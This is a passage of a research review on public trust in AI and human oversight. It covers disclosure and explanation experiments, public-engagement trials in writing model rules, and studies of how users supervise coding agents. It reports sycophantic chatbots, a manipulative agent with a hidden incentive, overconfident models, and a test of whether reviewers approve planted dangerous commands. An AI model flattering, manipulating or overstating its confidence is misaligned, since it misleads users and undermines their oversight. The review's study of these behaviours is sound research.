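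Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate assessments made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% of those who saw neither. Both groups would have done better by accepting all of the assistant's advice, which was right 75% of the time. The extra information helped mainly because it made people defer to an assistant that was better at the task than they were. If the assistant had been right only 25% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the extra information would have lowered their accuracy from about 50% to 46% (calculated from the published rates, not measured in the experiment).

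Earlier research found similar results. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that AI assistance improved people's decisions but that adding explanations did not improve them further. Another meta-analysis, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of them performed better alone.

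### Sources that people can check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effect of explanations to that of source links. Its 308 American participants each used an AI assistant to help answer eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided and controlled whether the assistant's answer was right. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the assistant.

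| What came with the answer | Agreed when the assistant was right | Agreed when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People shown only the assistant's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because its wrong answers matched what they already believed. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident, with average confidence rising from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale when the assistant was wrong.

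Providing sources made trust better placed, as a safeguard should, raising agreement with right answers by 6 points and reducing agreement with wrong ones by 10. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

Explanations can sometimes help people catch errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants did better on those. In one, the assistant wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations of Brazil and South America as about 213 million and 430 million. A reader can find this mistake by dividing the two numbers, but cannot make a similar check when a fluent explanation has no visible contradiction.

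*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar contrast. People who used an AI system's explanations more reported relying on the system more, while people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the system less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look for evidence.

Sources work only if they are real and somebody reads them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, all the sources were real and relevant, but participants opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could.

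In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines to 4,927 people, a sample representative of American adults. Adding references increased people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same when the references were broken or invented as when they were valid. People who trusted the results more spent less time examining them.

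This experiment directly tested whether people can tell a real safeguard from an empty one, and on average they could not. A frontier developer that publishes a long safety report with many references may gain trust in the same way, whatever the quality of the tests behind it. The experiments are a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can check over accounts of how careful the company has been, but they also suggest that most readers will not check it themselves.

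### Displays of confidence

An AI system could help people trust it accurately by showing them how likely it is to be right. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that showing this likelihood as a percentage can improve both performance and the calibration of trust, but that people find percentages hard to interpret and act on. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews research in which the confidence score beside each prediction had little effect on trust. People responded more to the system's stated accuracy and to the accuracy they saw for themselves.

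Li and Aral coloured parts of an AI answer to show how confident the system was. Trust fell when they marked only the low-confidence passages, and fell less when they marked both high- and low-confidence passages. They conclude that showing confidence lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low, but the experiment does not fully establish this because they did not test an answer with only high-confidence passages marked. Still, a company that wanted people to trust its product would have a reason to leave out the markings.

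Language models also express confidence in words, often misleadingly. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), models writing in English tend to be less accurate when they sound certain. One cause is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer answers that sound certain. Customers' choices therefore reward a system for sounding reliable even when it isn't.

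People can learn not to be misled by an AI's confidence if they quickly find out whether its answers were correct. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw only how confident an AI was, guessed whether its answer was correct, and were immediately told whether they had guessed right. Over many rounds they learned to correct for AIs that were overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident. This is the best evidence in these experiments that ordinary people can calibrate their trust. But the participants got repeated feedback on the system's actual performance, which the public seldom gets about a developer's safety claims.

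### Certificates and mathematical proofs

Governments and companies often propose certificates and labels as a quick way to produce well-placed trust. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether people respond to the strength of the assurance. They asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no stated safeguards. A second had an automated adviser whose processes a reliable agency had certified as unbiased. A third had an automated adviser with a mathematical proof guaranteeing that it would take their investment preferences into account. A fourth had a certified human adviser.

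A proof of this kind is much stronger than a test because it covers every possible input rather than a limited number of cases. It could guarantee, for example, that the adviser never recommends a risky portfolio to a cautious customer. Tausch and colleagues therefore expected people to trust the verified adviser most and the unlabelled one least.

The kind of assurance made almost no difference to trust. Participants tended to invest more with the verified adviser (a median of €65,000, against €50,000), but this difference was only descriptive. Their trust changed substantially after they learned whether an investment had succeeded or failed. A single investment is poor evidence about an adviser because its result depends partly on luck. The outcome still affected participants' trust more than the proof did, although the proof was better evidence that the adviser would respect their wishes.

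If the public judges AI developers in the same way, a company that has not yet had an accident will seem safe even if its precautions are poor. A careful company might lose trust over a failure that did little harm.

Other research on labels is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another in which they did not. Tausch and colleagues discuss a possible explanation, the "trust tipping point", according to which a label raises trust in a product that people doubt but adds little once they consider it trustworthy enough. If that is right, certificates have the most influence on trust in products that people doubt, so a certifier that approves bad systems could do a lot of damage.

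People also rate certificates as more important than their behaviour suggests. Tausch and colleagues cite survey research in which about 71% of investors with experience of automated advisers called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser.

The experiment with automated advisers does not test whether people can spot a worthless certificate, because participants could not investigate the agency that issued it. It also does not test an authority with enforcement powers, as Knowles and Richards proposed. People might learn to value a certificate after seeing the certifier refuse it to a well-known company, but the logo in the imaginary banking app had no such history.

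### The promise of a human in the loop

Companies and governments often reassure people that a human still makes the final decision. The political scientist Naomi Aoki tested this assurance in an online experiment published in 2021. In the paper's title, she stresses its importance for public trust in AI.

In more recent experiments that Ober describes, telling people that a human had reviewed the AI's output did not prevent a loss of trust in the person who used the AI. This is compatible with Aoki's finding, which concerned trust in AI itself. A patient might prefer an AI diagnosis that a doctor has reviewed to one that nobody has, and still think less of a doctor who consulted the AI.

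Whether an assurance that a human makes the final decision deserves trust depends on what the human adds. Participants in the used-car experiment were free to reject the AI's advice. When they did, they were more than twice as likely to overrule correct advice as wrong advice. A company could truthfully have told customers that a human made every final decision, even though those decisions would have been worse than the AI's own. The participants were members of the public judging car prices, and an experienced engineer reviewing a dangerous instruction might do much better. But the assurance would be equally true in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

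### Trust from flattery and manipulation

Conversational AI can win people's trust without giving them any evidence that it is reliable. One way is to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more than others trusted a neutral one, and became less willing to repair the relationship.

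To test whether a warning would help, Ibrahim and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's conduct as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a permanent banner saying that the chatbot was AI and might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same banner with an added statement about harm to relationships and well-being, a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, or no banner.

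Merely identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in its moral qualities, by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and made people slightly less inclined to use it again. But the warnings did not reliably make people less convinced that they were in the right or more willing to apologise and make amends. A small benefit is still possible, because the plausible range for some of these effects extended to about 0.2 standard deviations.

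People can therefore trust a chatbot less and still be influenced by it almost as much as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning changes what people think of the chatbot but not their feeling that it understands them. They cite a similar finding from a study of political discussions, in which warnings did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident. A lower trust rating is therefore weak evidence that someone has become harder to mislead.

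More specific warnings seem to work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed the manipulative tactics of an AI agent with a hidden incentive. People who saw the tactics changed their beliefs less. Their trust in the agent's good intentions averaged 3.51, compared with 5.02 among people who did not see the tactics, a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations. Without the warning, people placed considerable trust in a manipulative agent.

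After talking with the manipulative agent, participants also trusted AI in general less than before, whether or not they had seen its tactics exposed during the conversation. Real scandals may likewise make people more suspicious of all AI, which leaves careful developers with no advantage.

Trust also depends on what other people appear to think. Li and Aral displayed randomly generated approval figures beside AI search results, telling some participants that 65% to 95% of users had found an answer helpful and others that only 5% to 35% had. Participants trusted the answers more when the figures were high, though the figures were unrelated to the answers' quality. A company that advertises how many people use its chatbot may benefit from the same tendency.

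### From online tasks to AI developers

None of these experiments measured trust in a company that builds frontier models. Most asked people to judge a stranger, a chatbot or an imaginary product within a single session. Schilke and Reimann point out that their findings concern first encounters and may not apply to longer relationships. People form opinions of OpenAI or Google over years, through news reports, products and politics. The samples are also narrow. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* notes that all the experiments it reviews on disclosing AI use took place in the United States, the Netherlands or Britain.

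Schilke and Reimann expect disclosure of AI use to provoke less suspicion once people regard such use as normal. That would weaken the incentive to conceal AI use, but might also mean that people had stopped thinking about whether it was appropriate.

Field experiments on millions of real users would be more informative. Li and Aral observe that only the search companies can run such experiments on their own designs and are unlikely to publish the results. The companies may therefore know much more than the public about which features make people trust AI without good reason.

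Short experiments are still a fair test of whether disclosure alone will teach people whom to trust. The conditions were unusually favourable, since the questions had definite answers, the texts were short and the evidence was often one click away. Yet people accepted wrong answers because an explanation sounded good, and trusted invented references as much as real ones. They would probably do no better with a technical report on whether a model might deceive its developers.

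But not every member of the public has to read such reports. In the worked example based on *Trust or Check?*, it was enough for about 16% of users to keep checking. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* opened sources more often than that, but each worked alone and could not warn others about a bad answer. Outside the laboratory, a journalist or an academic who finds a fault in a safety report can publish it.

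## Trials of public engagement in AI decisions

In trials of public engagement, people tell a developer or a government what it should do, whereas experiments on disclosure measure how people interpret information that someone else has chosen to give them. Some developers expect a lot from public engagement. OpenAI, for example, has said it invests in public feedback "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how AI behaves.

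Whether a trial of public engagement helps safeguard human control over advanced AI depends on who took part, what they decided, and what the developer or government then had to do in response.

### How a thousand Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic trained Claude on a list of principles, called a constitution, that its own employees had compiled. It then worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that tries to give the public a say in AI, to find out what ordinary Americans would write instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

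A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter were confused and submitted off-topic statements. The filter was reasonable for a first attempt, but it excluded people who take no interest in AI and will still be affected by it.

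Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They did not discuss the statements with one another. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275 statements. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, one rejected proposal would have restricted people with a criminal record from using AI. It was presumably removed because a principle for training a chatbot cannot determine who gets an account. But it concerned who should have access to AI, which is closer to the question of control than most of the statements that were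 kept.

The researchers chose among the 275 statements using a score that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Polis sorted the participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. A statement's score was the estimated chance that a random member of one group agreed with it, multiplied by the same chance for the other group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, for example, the score would be 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723.

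*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as involving a kind of majority rule, but the scoring protects a minority better than that suggests. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group, about 65% of participants, would have scored zero if everyone in the smaller group had rejected it. The method does not protect a minority too small or too scattered to show up as a group.

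The length of Anthropic's own constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in it and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly to make the two documents comparable and partly because they feared that a very different list might disrupt the training.

Two of the statements that failed were that AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights and that it should do roughly the opposite. Huang and colleagues think the high agreement suggests that public participation could transcend partisan divides. This seems too hopeful because, although agreement was high even before the selection, many of the statements were hard to object to ("AI should be respectful"), and nobody asked participants what a chatbot should do when two such principles conflict.

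### From votes to a trained model

The researchers turned each statement into an instruction, so the one about respect became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Anthropic then trains the new model on those choices. It trained two small models this way, and the only difference was that one used the public's constitution and the other used the company's.

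About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The two models scored about the same on tests of language (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The model with the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, although Anthropic called the difference "clear but small".

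The models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer. Although the public's model was trained on Americans' wishes, its answers were two or three points less similar to Americans' own survey answers than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. That may be what the participants wanted, since they had asked for impartiality.

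None of these tests measured whether the model obeyed the public's principles. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later considered a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. Participants had no way to confirm that the rules they wrote took effect.

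Anthropic made little use of the exercise in its later models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from it, on understanding and accessibility for people with disabilities, and that most of Claude's principles were the same as in May 2023. Public input did change a commercial product, but Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to take.

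In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains the reasoning behind Claude's intended values. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and did not mention a public vote or panel in its announcement.

Anthropic has since asked many times more people about AI than took part in the 2023 exercise, but they answered questions and did not draft any rules. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that nearly 81,000 Claude users described their hopes and fears about AI in a study published in March 2026, and that the company uses what its researchers learn to change Claude's behaviour. In a separate survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses.

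### OpenAI's grants and its rulebook

OpenAI began by paying other people to design democratic processes for deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 each for these experiments. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), the grants covered only how models behave, and OpenAI encouraged applicants to choose questions that call for more than a yes or no.

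OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, learned from their trials. Public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be optimistic about AI, so relying on them will probably overstate the public's enthusiasm. One team produced guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccines, that each had the support of more than 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents. But every session also included a few people who thought it was wrong to restrict a chatbot's answers at all, and majority voting overruled them.

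Two of the teams found that participants became more likely to think the public could help guide AI. Their confidence would have risen just as much if OpenAI had discarded the results. The participants were testing methods, and OpenAI had no obligation to adopt their choices, though it did promise to form a team to build public input into its models.

The team's main published trial is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025). It involved about 1,000 people from 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English. For each of the sensitive prompts OpenAI picked, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. Instead, an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and OpenAI compared the model's rankings with the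 participants'.

The two matched about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks because OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the ranking model interpreted the Spec. Preferring one answer to another also doesn't mean endorsing the rule behind it.

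Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the amendments reflected what they had meant.

OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. A decent reason for this is that someone ranking four answers to one prompt can't tell whether a more permissive rule would let a propagandist manipulate people on a mass scale. But the rules at the top are the ones customers cannot override, so the public had the least influence over the strictest limits on the model.

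### Opinions before and after discussion

A deliberative poll gives people more chance to think. According to Democracy Technologies, the organisers poll a random, representative sample, bring its members together to discuss the issues, and then poll them again. James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the method in the late 1980s. It has since played a part in constitutional changes in Mongolia, so governments can act on the results if they want to.

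In November 2025 the Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft collaborated in the forum. Participants received briefing materials that academics and non-profit groups had checked for balance. Participants also questioned experts and talked in small groups online.

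Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine and finance. In discussion they were open to the riskier uses on certain conditions, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing. The Lab's announcement does not give the number of participants who changed their minds. Across the company forums that the Lab has run since 2023, participants on the whole viewed generative AI's effect on their lives more positively after the discussions.

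Participants' demand for approval might strengthen human control, unlike a warmer opinion of AI, because it would give people a practical power to stop a system before it does something irreversible. The demand is also useful market research for any company that wants to sell agents to hospitals and banks, and the announcement includes no promise by any of the six to build what participants asked for.

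Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll from the month before, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI law. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The Lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans. Without these groups, a change in opinion caused by a big news story that week could look like an effect of the discussions.

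This design measures changes of opinion better than the company trials did, but the Colorado sample is tiny. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Elected politicians could also act on the subject, but a university's poll has no legal force, so legislators were free to ignore it.

### A government that had to answer

On 6 October 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, as reported in the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), published by the country's medicines regulator, the MHRA, sets out how the government intends to carry them out. Anyone can now look up the government's answer to a recommendation and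 check later whether it did what it said it would.

None of the company trials left such a clear record. But the commission's members were appointed rather than randomly selected from the public, and a government may find it easier to accept advice from people it appointed. Accepting the advice is also only a promise until the new rules take effect.

Parliament can press the government to answer advice it did not ask for. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, complained that AI developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The front page of its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), gives the government two months to respond. The government may reject every recommendation, but it has to do so in public. Parliament or a regulator could set the same deadline for a reply to a citizens' panel.

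### What the public can add

The simplest argument for public engagement is that companies are already making these decisions. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, they are settling "by default" how much freedom AI agents should have and who answers for their mistakes. Opinion polls are a poor corrective because they give only broad indications of how the public would judge different proposals, as Frazier (2026) observes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Frazier also sees growing interest in alternatives.

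A fair process can also lead people to see a decision as legitimate even if they dislike it. Huang and colleagues borrow this idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of seeking the one true morality. Such legitimacy would help a regulator get the public cooperation it needs to restrain AI.

Engagement can also raise concerns that insiders have neglected. The disability principle is the best example from these trials, since members of the public specifically included accessibility in their list and Anthropic's employees did not. There is less evidence that the public sets limits experts would not. Participants wanted to approve an agent's actions, which many engineers would also recommend, although a company in a hurry might treat it as a nuisance.

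Ordinary people can make decisions about advanced AI even though they can't work out whether a model will accept correction. Experts would need to give them an honest estimate of the danger and ask how much of it they will accept in return for the benefits. Technical knowledge doesn't settle that question, and AI developers have a financial interest in the answer.

### Engagement for show

The trials give some support to critics who worry that advisory exercises lend approval to decisions companies have already made. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), the forum's guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, but not whether companies should build them. Fishkin said that by involving the public "we're building trust", but this is good only if the products turn out to deserve that trust.

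A company's constitution can have a similar effect even without public input. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the more thorough such a document is, the more it seems to resolve questions that should stay open to public debate. Adding a public vote could make this worse, because people might think the public had already decided those questions when a thousand volunteers had only chosen among statements about how a chatbot should behave.

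But these trials seem to have been sincere, since companies staging a show would have little reason to give critics so much evidence. Anthropic published the votes, listed its subjective choices and admitted several mistakes. OpenAI also released its data. Huang and colleagues wrote that they did not take lightly the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy, and they avoided claiming that the participants spoke for the American public.

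Defenders of engagement answer this objection by proposing to limit the company's freedom in advance. A developer could commit to adopting any proposal that passed a stated level of support. Or it could promise to publish a response to each proposal by a fixed date, give reasons for every refusal, and let participants reply. This is weaker because the company could still refuse, but journalists and regulators could judge its reasons.

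None of the company trials required the developer to adopt the results. OpenAI came closest to publishing a response in its 2025 exercise, when it reported which kinds of proposals it had adopted and which it had not. However, it reported this after its own internal review, and participants had no right of reply. The British healthcare response had the form that defenders of engagement want, but it was a response to an appointed commission.

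A company has good reasons to hesitate before binding itself to participants' decisions. Participants might choose something dangerous or impossible, and the finding that opinions can change from day to day is a reason not to treat a single vote as final. A developer could address much of this by asking a narrow question, giving people time to study it, and polling them twice before the result took effect.

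### Whether to build or release

None of these trials covered whether a developer should build or release a more capable system. Anthropic's participants decided how a chatbot should talk, and OpenAI's ranked a chatbot's answers. The Stanford forum discussed how to use agents that companies were already developing, and the Colorado poll excluded generative AI. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover organisational or governance decisions and could do harm by distracting people from them. OpenAI's preference for questions without a yes or no answer also largely excluded release decisions, since whether to release a model is ultimately a yes or no question.

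Ordinary people can be asked whether superintelligence should be built. The 2025 superintelligence statement would make public support a condition of building it, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the statement, has already polled Americans on the subject. Almost two-thirds wanted developers to wait for proof of safety or never to create superhuman AI, but respondents could not question experts from both sides. A deliberative poll would let them do so, and could show whether a majority still held that view after discussion.

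A citizens' panel probably could not meet before every release, and it would struggle to assess a model whose details the developer keeps secret. It could instead set conditions in advance, such as what level of risk is unacceptable or which failed safety tests should stop a release. A developer would have to accept those conditions before it knew whether its next model would meet them.

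## Whether people who trust AI systems keep supervising them

Conditions that a citizens' panel sets for a release protect people only if someone keeps checking that the developer meets them. AI systems that work under human supervision also need continued checking, and critics worry that people stop once they trust a system. Jones (2026), in the public lecture *Taming AI*, compares this to a self-driving car, where the driver becomes a supervisor and finally a passenger. Jones thinks people will give up control of AI in the same gradual way, by ceasing to check and question it.

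The game theorists define trust as reduced checking. Checking less does no harm if the system is reliable, or if people keep the checks that matter. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on which checks people give up.

### Following a wrong suggestion

Overreliance means accepting an AI system's output or action when it should have been questioned. One cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. A doctor makes the first kind by accepting a wrong diagnosis from a computer, and the second by overlooking a tumour because the computer did not flag it.

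*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on doctors who use AI. In one experiment it covers, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Suppose that very experienced radiologists review 100 suggestions from an AI system that is right 90% of the time. At the same rates, they would correct four or five of the ten wrong suggestions, but would misread about 16 of the 90 mammograms that the AI got right. The final readings would be about 79% correct, worse than the AI alone. Review by this group would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 72% of the time, and review by the inexperienced group only if it were right less than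 about 49% of the time. (These are calculations from the published rates, not results of the experiment.)

The experiment compared good advice with bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

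Automation bias does not necessarily make AI harmful overall. Sánchez also reviews a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with 105,934 participants. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common. Doctors can also trust AI too little. In another trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for the model alone.

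Average accuracy is a sensible measure for a hospital but less useful for judging human control over advanced AI, because the supervisor matters most in the rare case when the system does something dangerous.

### How much freedom users give a coding agent

Much of the evidence on how people supervise AI in ordinary work comes from software development. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. The approval and interruption rates come from the logs of users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations, so Claude classified details such as the reason for an interruption.

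People who had used the tool fewer than 50 times approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent before it stops.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise agents differently from new users and have not necessarily stopped supervising them. New users approve each step, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the first approach a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop". But The Decoder reported that experienced users do not intervene much more often than new users. The increase is one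 extra interruption in every 25 turns.

These figures don't show that individual users changed their habits. Those who distrusted the tool may have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions. The figures are also averages across all users with a given amount of experience, so the people who interrupt the agent may not be the ones who approve everything automatically. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered new users towards approving each action.

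### Less supervision or better supervision

If experienced users supervise by exception, their interruptions should catch mistakes, and some do. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had already received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. The interruption rate therefore overstates how often users spot errors.

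Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, offers better support for supervision by exception. People who knew the subject of their task well let Claude take about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices, and still got better results. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

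Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not long use of Claude Code. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify and whether they corrected its mistakes, so the measure already included good supervision. The study suggests that people who understand the work can delegate a lot of it and still supervise well, but it doesn't show that using Claude Code teaches them to do so.

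People may also intervene less because there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tested coding agents with simulated users, found that more capable agents needed less correction.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a check from outside the company, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of them, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. They pushed back about as often when the agent had written more than 99% of the final code as when they had written it themselves, so users who delegated nearly all the writing were evidently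 not passive.

But the code from these heavily delegated sessions was less secure. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and the agent wrote the code together and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a likely explanation is that users complain when a program fails to do what they asked and overlook faults that leave it working normally. If so, frequent pushback from users does little to protect against hidden dangers.

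Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had reported the opposite and described the agent's questions as an important form of oversight. Both studies could be right, because the open-source developers were early adopters who may work differently from other customers. Still, the disagreement makes it risky to count on an agent to ask for help.

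Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of human approval. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, but this on its own proves little because most of the requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

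Anthropic published these results to justify a new default, under which an automated check approves most actions, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes would have done them no harm, and people probably guard their own files more carefully. The decline within sessions still suggests that people pay less attention as requests repeat, unless those who got through 50 requests were careless from the start. Users look more closely at decisions that come up less often. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, though some of those plans may be unwelcome rather than dangerous.

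People also seem to supervise agents less on harder work. In its sample of agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis by a software company, reports little human involvement in 9% of short turns and 83% of the longest. This contrast is partly an artefact, because Jellyfish ended a turn whenever the user typed something, so a turn could become very long only if the user left the agent alone.

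More usage data of the same kind would not settle which reading is right. When an action goes ahead unreviewed, nobody knows whether a reviewer would have caught a mistake in it. A click on "approve" doesn't show that the user read the request, and a user who never interrupts a session may have watched it closely and been satisfied. Someone may also review the code later, outside the record. The logs also don't measure trust, because a user who approves everything may be tired or late for a deadline. The test with planted commands can show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but it doesn't measure trust either.

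### People whose job is to catch errors

Professionals who review AI decisions have more at stake than paid testers, and they often show less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when professionals did tasks that matched their real work.

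A randomised trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied the assessments a chatbot gave them. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish their clinical notes from those of doctors who had not seen one. This is good evidence against blind acceptance, although the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

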